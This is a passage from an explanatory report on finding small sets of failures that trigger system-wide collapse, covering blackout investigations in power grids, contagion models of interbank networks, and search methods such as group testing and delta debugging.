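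Knowing the vulnerable set still helps in the search for triggers. Yang and colleagues found that in cascades that cut off at least 300 MW, the initial outages tended to be closer to each other and to a vulnerable line than in smaller cascades. Clarfeld and colleagues similarly found that the two components of a dangerous pair are usually much closer together than those of a harmless pair. This resembles Watts's model, where a seed next to a large group of vulnerable nodes can start a cascade. Distance is only a rough guide, though, because rerouted power can overload lines far from the original outage.

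A line's position in the network also affects its vulnerability. Lines on dead-end branches almost never overheated, since power can't be rerouted through them. In the more interconnected parts of the network, between 7% and 19% of links were vulnerable. The most densely connected of these links failed most often, probably because they run parallel to many other routes and take on flow when one of them fails.

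The lines at risk also depend on how the grid is run, and high demand isn't always the most dangerous condition. On a 73-bus test grid, Rezaei and colleagues found that the risk of very large blackouts was highest at about 70% of normal load. At that level, the cheapest way to meet demand relied on distant generators and loaded the long lines close to their limits. At higher load, more of the power came from local generators. A different way of sharing production among the generators almost eliminated the risk of large blackouts but cost more.

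Because the same few lines overheat repeatedly, Yang and colleagues suggest using records of past failures to decide which lines to upgrade first. This would work only if engineers counted primary failures separately, because secondary failures are more common and more evenly spread. Upgrading the vulnerable lines could make others vulnerable, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis after each upgrade.

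## What blackout investigations show about contingency lists

A contingency list contains the outages that a grid operator simulates in advance, and searching for dangerous combinations makes it longer. Investigators have examined four large blackouts in enough detail to suggest whether a longer list would have helped: North America in 2003, Europe in 2006, the south-western United States in 2011, and Spain and Portugal in 2025. Operators mostly lacked correct information about the grid, skipped a calculation, or used models that left out how the failure would spread. A list that was too short does not seem to have been the main problem in any of the four.

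### Three blackouts before 2025

The blackout of 8 September 2011 began when a single 500 kV line failed during maintenance. Its flow moved to other lines, where voltages dropped and equipment overloaded. The cascade lasted 11 minutes and left 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico without power, according to *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout* (Mirheydar, 2012).

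The minimum trigger set was therefore a single outage, which the N-1 rule already covers. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) lists the official findings. Operators had not updated the neighbouring networks in their next-day models, and they could not see enough of those networks in real time. They often overlooked the effect of equipment below 100 kV, and they had not studied how automatic protection schemes would act. A list of outage pairs calculated with the same models would have contained the same errors.

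In 2006 the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a 380 kV line for a planned outage. It judged from experience, without a simulation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule. EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge, notes that this judgement was wrong. Operators then hurriedly changed the connections at a substation, again without calculating the effect, which caused the first line to trip. The European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. An ordinary N-1 calculation before the planned outage would have revealed the danger.

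The 2003 blackout is a better case for longer lists. It began when three high-voltage lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and failed within about 40 minutes, and a list of every three-line outage would have included this one. But there was enough time between outages for operators to repeat the N-1 check and reduce the flow on the remaining lines.

Before the blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, operators didn't act because they didn't know what was happening. The alarm system at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had failed without its operators noticing. For much of the afternoon, the regional coordinator also lacked a working state estimator, a program that calculates the current state of the grid from measurements. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes both failures.

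### How rising voltage blacked out Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the first in Europe to spread through excessive voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and equipment such as coils and capacitors without doing useful work. Voltage rises when a grid has too much reactive power and falls when generators or other equipment absorb more of it. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while heavily loaded lines consume it. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, voltage rises because the absorption stops and because the lines that carried the generator's output become less loaded. Other generators may then disconnect to protect themselves from the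 higher voltage, causing it to rise further.

The trouble began with oscillations in power and voltage from 12:03. Spain's grid operator reduced exports to France and Portugal and put more lines into service to damp them. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains that these steps worked but raised the voltage. The operator also asked for a gas plant in the south to start up and help control voltage, but this would have taken an hour and a half. At 12:30 voltages were still within their limits, though rising. The grid collapsed less than four minutes later:

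| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

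The first three losses totalled about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds. As generation fell, automatic protection disconnected customers to rebalance demand with supply. This is the standard defence against a power shortage, but here it reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage further.

### Why the voltage was out of control

ENTSO-E's panel found several interacting causes, including the narrow margin between the highest normal voltage and the level at which generators disconnect. Spain allows up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien points out in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that the rules let generators disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. The margin was therefore at most 5 kV. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), some voltages that day rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, fast enough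 to cross a 5 kV margin within ten seconds.

Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant producing 100 MW absorbs about 20 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power. If it halves its output, it absorbs only about 10 Mvar, even if the voltage is already too high. In the last minute before the Granada loss, many renewable plants were reducing their output to follow their schedules.

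Conventional plants were supposed to respond to the voltage, but some did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. EPRG (2026) reports that only ten were providing this voltage control, and few of them were in the south. Another plant in the south-west had become unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica had not scheduled a replacement.

The grid also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but operators switched them by hand. They had disconnected some earlier because the oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

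Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. In Granada, a transformer that linked generators to the 400 kV grid tripped on its 220 kV side while the voltage on the 400 kV side was below 418 kV, well within the limit. Red Eléctrica suspects that the transformer had not adjusted quickly enough to the rising voltage, so the voltage was too high only on the generators' side. The generators had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, and after they disconnected, the voltage at the substation rose to 424 kV.

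Red Eléctrica puts most of the blame on generators that did not follow the rules. EPRI, a US research institute, emphasises Spain's long-standing problems with high voltage, its shortage of equipment that controls voltage automatically, and the operator's frequent manual switching. Both organisations have interests to consider, because Red Eléctrica ran the grid and the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review. ENTSO-E's panel supports parts of both accounts and does not assign liability.

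### What the N-1 checks covered

The grid was N-1 secure in all the operators' coordination calculations that morning, according to an article on the final report in the trade publication Digital Substation. EPRI reviewed the official reports published up to October 2025 and found no results from real-time contingency analysis, so it could not tell whether the operator's tools would have given a warning.

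The assumptions behind the checks may explain why a grid close to collapse could pass them. In its press release *The SO presents its report* (2025), the system operator, Red Eléctrica, explains that its daily voltage-control calculations assumed that all generators would meet their obligations. A model with that assumption leaves out what happened on 28 April, when conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than required and some plants disconnected while the voltage was still within its limits.

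The grid can also change so quickly that the result of a real-time check is out of date before anyone reads it. EPRI notes that such tools typically run every 5 to 15 minutes, yet in one ten-minute period the Spanish operators took 17 reactors out of service, put five lines back into service and changed the voltage settings of direct-current links twice.

Red Eléctrica argues that the blackout was far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. It lists 18 circumstances and numbers some of them from N-1 to N-12. No exhaustive search could cover sets of 12, but this count mixes causes and effects. The first two numbered items are oscillations, and the next two are generators that failed to control voltage as expected. Most of the later ones are plants that disconnected after the voltage had risen, so they are part of the cascade, not the set of failures that triggered it.

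By 12:32:57 the loss of the Granada transformer alone may have been enough to start the collapse, although the rising voltage might soon have disconnected another plant anyway. If the transformer was enough, the minimum trigger set at that moment had one member. A simulation of this single outage would have shown the danger only if the model included generators that absorbed too little reactive power and disconnected too early.

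### What contingency lists miss

The four blackouts involved different gaps, and more combinations would have helped with only some of them:

| What was missing | Examples | Would more combinations have helped? | What else would have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct picture of the grid's current state | Failed alarms in 2003, outdated models of neighbouring grids in 2011 | No | Better data |
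| The way the failure spread | Overvoltage cascade in 2025 | No | A better model |
| Actual protection settings | A German line in 2006, generators in 2025 | No | Better data, used in the model |
| Shared causes of outages | Overgrown trees in 2003, the voltage rise in 2025 | Yes, if chosen by shared cause | Data on what makes components fail together |
| Time to respond between outages | 2006 and 2025 | Yes, if the model was right | Automatic controls and larger safety margins |

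With good data, operators can often avoid checking combinations of failures in advance, because after one component fails they only need to check the loss of each remaining one. This works only if they know about the first outage and have time to act on the result. In 2003, operators had enough time but lacked this information.

Testing a longer list of contingencies doesn't help if the model leaves out the mechanism that causes the cascade. Most search methods for power grids use the DC approximation, which holds voltage constant and ignores reactive power. With such a model, an engineer could test every set of 12 outages without finding an overvoltage cascade. EPRI describes a similar problem in Brazil in 2023, where the operator's models did not accurately represent inverters, the electronics that connect solar and wind plants to the grid. A single 500 kV line tripped and started a cascade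 that the operator had not known was possible, and about 30 million people lost power.

Engineers can model the Iberian mechanism now that they know about it, and *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the blackout on a standard test grid. There had also been warnings. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, voltages in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes, passed 440 kV in places and caused some grid users to disconnect. Simulating further disconnections during such a rise would probably have been more useful than adding more line outages to the contingency list.

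A model that includes the right mechanism also needs the correct protection settings. In 2006 the protection devices at the two ends of the heavily loaded Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line had different settings. The *Interim Report* (2006) from UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, criticises E.ON Netz for giving this difference no specific attention.

Settings are harder to collect from thousands of small solar systems. After inverters disconnected during a nationwide blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid owner went door to door to collect the inverters' records. In Spain, investigators could not establish why some generators tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that its sequence of events may be missing some trips. Some settings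 that mattered may therefore still be unknown.

Some of the outages had a shared cause. The three Ohio lines ran near untrimmed trees, and the Spanish plants all faced the same rapid rise in voltage. An engineer could simulate the voltage rise and see which plants disconnect, rather than test every combination of plants. Typical contingency tools simulate only physical faults, such as the loss of a line. EPRI similarly proposes adding oscillations to a simulation to see how the grid responds.

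Longer lists are most useful for outages that follow one another within seconds. The timeline in Neumaier's *Hintergründe zum Stromausfall vom 4.11.06* (2006) shows a series of lines tripping between 22:10:13 and 22:10:31. Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, put the point of no return in Spain at 21 seconds after the Granada loss, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Nobody can repeat an N-1 check and adjust the grid that quickly. Operators have to know about a dangerous combination beforehand, so they can run the grid with more spare capacity or prepare an automatic response.

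### The blackouts that did not happen

Blackout investigations give a biased sample of how well contingency lists work. When an operator finds a dangerous outage on a list and adjusts the grid in time, there is no blackout to investigate. If contingency lists prevented 95 of 100 potential blackouts, investigators would see only the five that the lists failed to prevent.

Before an incident in the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, planners had identified three outages that could endanger the grid that week and prepared a response to each, according to ENTSO-E (2025). The day-ahead analysis also included changes at two substations to keep the grid secure. Such precautions normally go unreported, and these became public only because something else went wrong.

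A broken wire took a 400 kV line out of service, and generation in one part of the grid then fell unexpectedly. This fall caused overloads to grow a couple of minutes after the line was lost, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). A list of pairs might have included this combination if planners had treated the loss of generation as a possible contingency.

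The 2006 investigation also supports screening, since E.ON Netz had not properly carried out an N-1 check before the blackout. But this supports checking single outages, which operators already have to do. To show that longer lists prevent blackouts, researchers would need records of how often operators changed their plans because of a dangerous combination, and simulations of what would have happened if they had not.

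## Which banks can bring down a financial system

Bank supervisors, like grid operators, have to find dangerous combinations of failures, but bank failures spread through contracts. A bank that can't repay its debts leaves its creditors with losses, and those losses may stop the creditors from repaying their own debts.

### How losses pass along debts

Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published the standard model of this process in 2001. Each bank has outside assets, such as mortgages and government bonds, as well as claims on other banks. It pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, and its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims. Let L_i be the total debt of bank i, c_i its outside assets, and a_ji the share of bank j's payments that goes to bank i. The total that bank i pays is then

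p_i = min(L_i, c_i + Σ a_ji × p_j).

Each bank's payment depends on what other banks pay, and their payments may depend on its own. The solution is a fixed point, a list of payments that satisfies every bank's equation at once. *Systemic values-at-risk and their sample-average approximations* (2024) calls this list by its usual name, a clearing vector.

Eisenberg and Noe's method for calculating what each bank pays, which *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) calls the fictitious default algorithm, first assumes that every bank pays in full. It identifies the banks that still couldn't cover their debts, recalculates all payments with those banks in default, and repeats the check until it finds no new defaults. Every round except the last adds at least one default, so the calculation is fast even for a large network.

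In the following example, three banks form a chain:

| Bank | Outside assets | Claim | Debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | none | 10 to B | 1 |
| B | 2 | 10 on A | 10 to C | 2 |
| C | 5 | 10 on B | 12 to outsiders | 3 |

Equity is what remains after a bank has paid its debts, and it absorbs losses first. If A's outside assets fall in value by 4, A can pay B only 7. B then has 9 and pays all of it to C. This gives C 14, so it can pay the 12 it owes and keep 2. A and B default, but C survives. For all three banks to default, the loss at A must exceed 6, the sum of their equities.

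Debts alone pass losses on without adding to them. If A loses 7, the three banks' equity absorbs 6 and outsiders lose the remaining 1. The cascade is also monotone, because a larger initial loss never increases what any bank can pay.

### Why direct losses rarely spread far

Debts don't add to losses, so the damage one bank can do to others has a limit. *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) cites an estimate by Duarte and Jones that 48% of bank holding companies' debts are to other financial firms. Suppose a bank with that share has outside assets of 100 and equity of 8. If its assets fall by 10, its equity absorbs 8 and its creditors lose 2, of which about 1 falls on other financial firms.

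Even if all the bank's outside assets became worthless, other financial firms would lose at most 48% of 92, or about 44. The bank therefore can't ruin a group of firms whose combined equity is more than 44, however the debts among them are arranged. Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young published a general form of this limit in 2015. For a bank that has outside assets c and equity w, and owes a share β of its debts to other financial firms, the limit is β(c − w).

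Simulations give similar results. In 2011, Christian Upper reviewed simulations of interbank lending in several countries and concluded that chains of default were unlikely, though he couldn't rule them out. When a chain did occur, it could bring down a substantial part of the banking system.

The limit assumes that default costs nothing, that asset prices don't fall when banks sell, and that banks keep paying each other as long as they can. A small loss can do much more damage when any of these assumptions fails.

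### Default costs, fire sales and frozen payments

*Computation of systemic risk measures* (2019) credits Rogers and Veraart with adding default costs to the model in 2013. These costs include legal fees and the losses from selling assets in a hurry. Jackson and Pernoud cite several estimates that default costs are about 20% to 30% of a failed bank's assets.

Suppose every default in the chain destroys 2. If A loses 2.1, it has 8.9 left, which is less than its debt. The default reduces this to 6.9, which A pays to B. B then also has 8.9, so it defaults and pays 6.9 to C. C has 11.9, just short of its debt of 12, so it defaults too. A loss of just over 2 is enough to make all three banks default, compared with just over 6 without default costs. The total damage is 8.1, the initial 2.1 plus three default costs of 2.

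If banks owe each other money in a circle, default costs can make a collapse possible without any initial loss. Jackson and Pernoud describe a ring in which each bank owes an amount D to the next, has outside assets p, and loses a fraction a of all its assets if it defaults. Each bank can pay its debt if the others pay theirs. But if p is less than a × D, the model has a second solution in which every bank defaults.

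For example, suppose D = 10, p = 2 and a = 0.3. If every bank pays in full, each has equity of 2. But if each bank receives only 4.67 from its debtor, it has 6.67, which isn't enough to pay 10. It defaults, loses 30% of what it has and passes on 4.67, so the next bank must default too. Fear that others won't pay can therefore be enough to cause a collapse. In such a ring the minimum trigger set may be empty, depending on which of the two solutions occurs.

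Fire sales spread losses between banks that have no contracts with each other, so a map of interbank debts does not show these links. Suppose two banks each hold 100 of the same bond and have equity of 3. If one has to sell quickly and pushes the price down by 4%, the other loses 4 and fails.

Fire sales can also produce two possible outcomes even when the debts don't form a circle. In one of Jackson and Pernoud's examples, a bank slightly short of money owes a debt to a second bank. If the second bank survives, the first can sell its assets for nearly their full value and repay almost everything, which keeps the second bank solvent. If both fail, the first bank's assets sell for nothing, so it repays nothing, which causes the second bank to fail.

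### DebtRank

Stefano Battiston and co-authors introduced DebtRank in 2012 to measure how much damage a bank's distress would do to others, including damage that occurs before any bank defaults. When a bank loses some of its equity, DebtRank reduces the value of its creditors' claims by the same percentage, or by a fixed fraction of that percentage. This lowers the creditors' own equity, which reduces the value of claims on them.

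If A in the chain loses 0.06, it loses 6% of its equity. B's claim on A therefore falls by 6%, or 0.6, which is 30% of B's equity. C's claim on B then falls by 30%, or 3, which is all of C's equity. In the Eisenberg–Noe model, C fails only if A loses more than 6, a hundred times as much.

The two models value claims differently. Eisenberg and Noe count a claim at full value until the debtor can't pay, so the debtor's equity works as a buffer. In DebtRank, creditors mark down the claim after the debtor's first loss, perhaps because default has become more likely. The strictly proportional markdown is a simplification, and it has an extreme effect here because the banks have lent so much relative to their equity.

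In a network with circular lending, losses can return to the bank where they started. The 2012 version of DebtRank lets each bank pass on distress only once, which prevents endless repetition. Later versions let losses circulate, and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of interbank leverages determines whether they die out or grow. This matrix lists each bank's loans to every other bank, divided by the lender's equity. If the eigenvalue is above 1, even a small shock keeps growing.

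### The official list of systemic banks

Regulators use a simpler method that doesn't simulate a cascade. The Financial Stability Board, a body of central banks, finance ministries and supervisors, publishes an annual list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), each bank's score combines 13 indicators in five categories: size, links to other financial firms, how easily others could replace the bank's services, complexity, and cross-border business. The score depends on the bank's share of worldwide activity, calculated using global totals published by the Basel Committee (2025), which runs the scoring.

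The score determines how much additional capital a bank must hold, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the full list of 25 November 2026:

| Additional capital | Banks |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | None |
| 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 2% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
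| 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

Regulators try to keep the top category empty to deter banks from growing further. The 29 banks are the same as in 2025, but BNP Paribas moved up a category and MUFG moved down. The Federal Reserve sets the actual capital requirement for American banks (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

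### Why a ranking can miss a dangerous pair

DebtRank and the official score both rate banks one at a time, so neither shows which banks are dangerous together. Suppose four banks, U, V, P and Q, have borrowed from other banks that each have equity of 5, and a bank that fails repays nothing. U owes 4.5 to each of ten lenders, and V owes 4.5 to each of ten different lenders. P and Q each owe 4 to every bank in a third group of ten.

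| Banks that fail | Lenders' total losses | Lenders ruined |
|---|---|---|
| U or V alone | 45 | 0 |
| P or Q alone | 40 | 0 |
| U and V | 90 | 0 |
| P and Q | 80 | 10 |

A ranking by losses puts U and V first, but their lenders all survive even if both fail. P and Q rank lower but are far more dangerous as a pair because they share ten lenders. Either failure alone leaves each lender with equity of 1, and the second failure ruins all ten. Damage, measured by the number of ruined banks, is therefore not submodular, so the guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply.

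Extra capital at U and V would not prevent this collapse. A supervisor would have to simulate pairs of failures or look for banks that rely on the same lenders.

### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test starts with a level of loss and looks for the smallest shock that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test calculates the losses from a given scenario, such as a fall in house prices. Individual banks in the United Kingdom and the European Union already have to run reverse stress tests on themselves, but Grigat and Caccioli found no earlier research that applied the idea to an interbank network.

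They used the version of DebtRank in which losses can circulate, and defined the collapse as every one of the 44 European banks losing at least a given share of its equity, such as 10%. The strength of amplification, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of interbank leverages after any scaling. If all banks have the same leverage and each suffers a lasting outside loss u, their total loss after T steps is

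u × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1)).

With 20 steps and λ = 0.5, this sum is about 2, so an outside loss of 5% of equity at every bank leads to a final loss of 10%. With λ = 1, an outside loss of 0.5% is enough to cause the same final loss. With λ = 1.5, the sum is more than 6,600, and an outside loss of about 0.0015% is enough.

Real banks differ, so researchers also have to find which banks to shock and when. Grigat and Caccioli minimised the sum of the squared changes in outside losses, which is lower for many small shocks than for one large one. Ten losses of 1% score a tenth as much as a single loss of 10%. The smallest shock by this measure may therefore involve all 44 banks.

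As λ rose, however, the smallest shock was concentrated in fewer banks. At λ = 1.5, shocking only the five most important banks produced about 70% of the losses, according to the paper's text, although a figure caption gives 50% for the top ten. When λ was above 1, giving these banks a larger share of any additional capital worked better than raising every bank's capital equally. Below 1, the two policies worked about equally well.

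The ranking was fairly stable when the researchers randomly changed each bank's equity by up to 10%. Banks moved 0.8 places on average and never more than six. But the researchers had no data on individual loans, so they estimated them from each bank's total lending and borrowing. This estimate made every bank a lender to every other. They also treated λ as a variable, so the results don't show how close the European system was to the dangerous range.

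### When the worst shock is hard to find

A financial system may have few enough important banks to test every combination. The 29 banks on the official list form 406 pairs and about 537 million sets of any size. If their debts are ordinary and their contracts are known, a computer could calculate what would happen if each set failed. *Debt Swapping for Risk Mitigation in Financial Networks* (2021) shows that calculating the most harm that k bank failures could do to a particular bank is NP-hard in general, but feasible when k is a small constant.

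Supervisors may also want to know which fall in asset prices would do the most damage, which means considering a much more varied set of shocks. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2015) studies banks that own shares in one another and suffer an extra, sudden loss when their value falls below a threshold. It assumes that the regulator knows every holding and price. The regulator can calculate the failures quickly if it also knows which assets will fall, but if it knows only the total fall in value, finding the largest possible number of failures is NP-hard.

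The proof uses two groups of banks. Each bank in the first group owns one asset and fails if that asset loses a small amount of value. Each bank in the second group owns shares in some of the banks in the first and fails only if enough of those banks fail. A shock large enough to ruin K banks in the first group does the most damage if those same K banks can bring down many in the second.

The regulator therefore has to find K banks in the first group that are all linked to the same K banks in the second. Finding the largest such arrangement is known to be NP-hard. The problem resembles finding P and Q, whose failures are dangerous because they hit the same lenders.

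Even a rough estimate of the worst case can be too hard to compute. Hemenway and Khanna add further banks so that a network with a large arrangement of this kind can suffer far more failures than one with only small arrangements. With 100 added banks for each bank in the second group and K = 10, a network with a full 10-by-10 arrangement can suffer at least 1,020 failures, while one whose largest arrangement is 2 by 2 can suffer at most 212. A reasonably accurate estimate would distinguish the two networks, but under standard assumptions no fast method can always do this once the networks are large.

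The result holds even without circular holdings. It depends on the sudden losses at the threshold, so it doesn't carry over directly to the Eisenberg–Noe model. It also concerns the worst possible shock, however unlikely. A stress test may still estimate likely losses well but miss a rare shock of the same size that would cause a collapse.

### Credit default swaps

A credit default swap is a contract that pays its holder when a third party, called the reference, fails to repay its debts. The payment rises as the reference repays less, so one bank's default can make another bank richer. Cascades are then no longer monotone, because an additional failure may save a bank.

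Such contracts can make the outcome of a shock hard to define. Suppose bank Y owes outsiders 10, and its only asset is a claim of 10 on bank X. X's only asset is a swap on Y that pays 10 if Y repays nothing and proportionally less if Y repays part of its debt. If Y repays everything, X receives nothing from the swap and can't pay Y, so Y can't repay. If Y repays nothing, X receives 10 and pays Y, which can repay in full. The only consistent outcome is that Y repays half. If default costs consume everything a failed bank has, Y can't repay half, and no consistent outcome exists.

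Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston added these swaps to the Eisenberg–Noe model and proved that finding even approximately consistent payments is PPAD-complete, as *Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives* (2023) recounts. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Swaps can therefore make it hard to test even a single set of failures, whereas with ordinary debts each test is easy and the difficulty lies in the number of sets.

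Later researchers studied how much error must be allowed before the problem becomes easy. The error is the largest gap between the share of its debts that a bank repays in a proposed solution and the share it could repay given what the other banks pay. In *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks*, Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby (2024) proved that the problem remains hard with an error of about 10 percentage points, under a strict definition that also requires clearly solvent banks to pay in full.

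*Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps*, a preprint by Čertík (2026), reports that under a looser definition without this requirement, the problem is hard for every error below about 25.3 percentage points, and a fast algorithm works for every error above about 28.3. An error of 28.3 points could make a bank that repays all its debts look like one that repays less than three quarters of them. If every seller of swaps is certain to be able to pay, the algorithm works for errors above about 17.2 points. That condition can fail in a crisis, as it did in 2008, when the insurer AIG couldn't meet its obligations on many of the derivatives it had sold and the government had to intervene.

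### The cheapest rescue

A rescue can spread through a network as a failure can. If a government gives one bank enough money to pay its debts, that bank's creditors may be able to pay theirs. Finding the cheapest rescue then resembles finding a minimum trigger set, except that the aim is to start a cascade of repayments.

Jackson and Pernoud assume that a defaulting bank pays nothing until it can pay in full. If banks always settle on the best consistent outcome, the cheapest rescue is easy to calculate, because the government only has to give each bank whatever it would still lack if all the others paid. If payments have frozen, as in the ring, finding the cheapest rescue is NP-hard.

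In one example, four banks each have 0.5 in outside assets. Bank 2 owes 2 to bank 3, bank 3 owes 1 each to banks 1 and 4, and banks 1 and 4 each owe 1 to bank 2. If no bank pays, rescuing either bank 2 or bank 3 costs 1.5 and restores all the payments. Rescuing banks 1 and 4 instead costs 0.5 each, for a total of 1. They then pay bank 2, which pays bank 3, and all four banks are solvent.

The cheaper rescue involves more banks because it also uses the 0.5 that banks 1 and 4 each already have. Jackson and Pernoud show that in networks with a few central banks surrounded by smaller ones, starting with the smaller banks is always cheaper. The government can in principle recover money it spends only to unfreeze payments, because the rescued banks eventually receive what others owe them. It can't recover what it gives to banks that would have been short even if everyone had paid.

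## Searching when only a simulator is available

For many systems, nobody can write down the rule by which failures spread. Examples include a web service built from a hundred interacting programs and a group of language-model agents. An analyst can only make a chosen set of components fail, run the system or a simulation of it, and see whether system-wide failure follows. The total running time of the search is then the number of runs multiplied by the time each run takes.

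### Testing many components at once

Suppose exactly one pair among 1,000 components starts a cascade. If each run fails only two components, finding that pair can take 499,500 runs, because a run without a cascade rules out only the pair it tested. If the cascade is monotone, a single run that fails 500 components without starting a cascade rules out all 124,750 pairs among them.

Each run gives a yes or a no, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Eighteen runs can distinguish 2¹⁸ = 262,144 pairs, which is too few, and 19 can distinguish 524,288. Any search for a hidden pair therefore needs at least 19 runs in the worst case. For a hidden triple, there are 166,167,000 possibilities, so the search needs at least 28.

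Group testing is the study of such searches. It probably began with Robert Dorfman's proposal during the Second World War to screen soldiers for syphilis by mixing their blood samples, so that one negative test would clear a whole group. A single infected soldier makes a mixed sample positive, but a trigger set is harder to detect, as Buzas and Warrington point out, because the test is positive only if the tested set contains every member. Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests*, cite a proof that finding a single hidden pair still takes at most a constant number of tests more than the information bound.

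A binary search comes close. The analyst numbers the components from 1 to 1,000 and fails the first 500. If nothing happens, the next run fails the first 750; if that causes a cascade, the next fails the first 625. After at most ten runs, the analyst knows the smallest number of components, counted from the start of the list, that causes a cascade. If the pair is 340 and 720, this number is 720, so component 720 belongs to the pair. The analyst then keeps 720 failed, searches the first 719 in the same way, and finds 340 in at most ten more runs.

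The total is at most 20 runs for a pair, or 30 for a triple. Random Chemistry, which shrinks a set at random, takes about 36 runs on average for a pair and 51 for a triple, according to Buzas and Warrington's formula for the best set sizes.

Large tests aren't always useful, however. If system-wide failure means that 40% of components have failed, a run that starts by failing half of them meets that threshold even without a cascade. Suppose the analyst can fail at most 100 components at a time. Dividing the components into 20 groups of 50 and failing two groups together covers every pair in 190 runs. Once a run causes a cascade, a binary search finds the pair in at most 14 more runs. The limit makes the search about ten times as long, but 204 runs are still far fewer than the 499,500 needed to test every pair separately.

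The number of simulations can also be a poor guide to computing time. Clarfeld and Eppstein compared a binary search with Random Chemistry on the western US grid model. Both methods started from the same random sets of 96 components, of which 97.2% were harmless. Including failed attempts, the binary search needed a median of 56 simulations for each trigger set it found, and Random Chemistry needed 68. But Random Chemistry took about 10% less time, because the binary search ran into more cascades, and simulating a cascade took 4 to 29 times as long as simulating a harmless set of the same size.

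### Delta debugging

*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) presented delta debugging, an algorithm for shrinking an input that makes a program fail. It doesn't assume that failures are monotone. The algorithm divides a failing set into pieces, then tests each piece alone and the set with each piece removed. If one of these smaller sets still fails, the algorithm continues with that set. Otherwise it divides the current set into smaller pieces.

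In their example, the set has eight elements and the program fails only when 1, 7 and 8 are all present:

| Current set | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Two halves | Neither half fails |
| 1 to 8 | Four pairs | No pair fails alone, but the set still fails without 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Three pairs | The set still fails without 5 and 6 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Two pairs | Neither pair fails |
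| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Four single elements | No element fails alone, but the set still fails without 2 |
| 1, 7, 8 | Three single elements | Removing any element stops the failure |

The algorithm runs the simulator on 17 different sets. Removing elements one at a time would have taken only eight runs here. Delta debugging is more useful when a large set has few relevant elements, because it can discard half of the set at once. For n elements, it takes at most 2 log₂ n runs if a single element causes the failure by itself, but n² + 3n in the worst case. For 1,000 elements, these limits are about 20 runs and about a million.

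The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single element stops the failure. In a monotone system, a 1-minimal set is also minimal.

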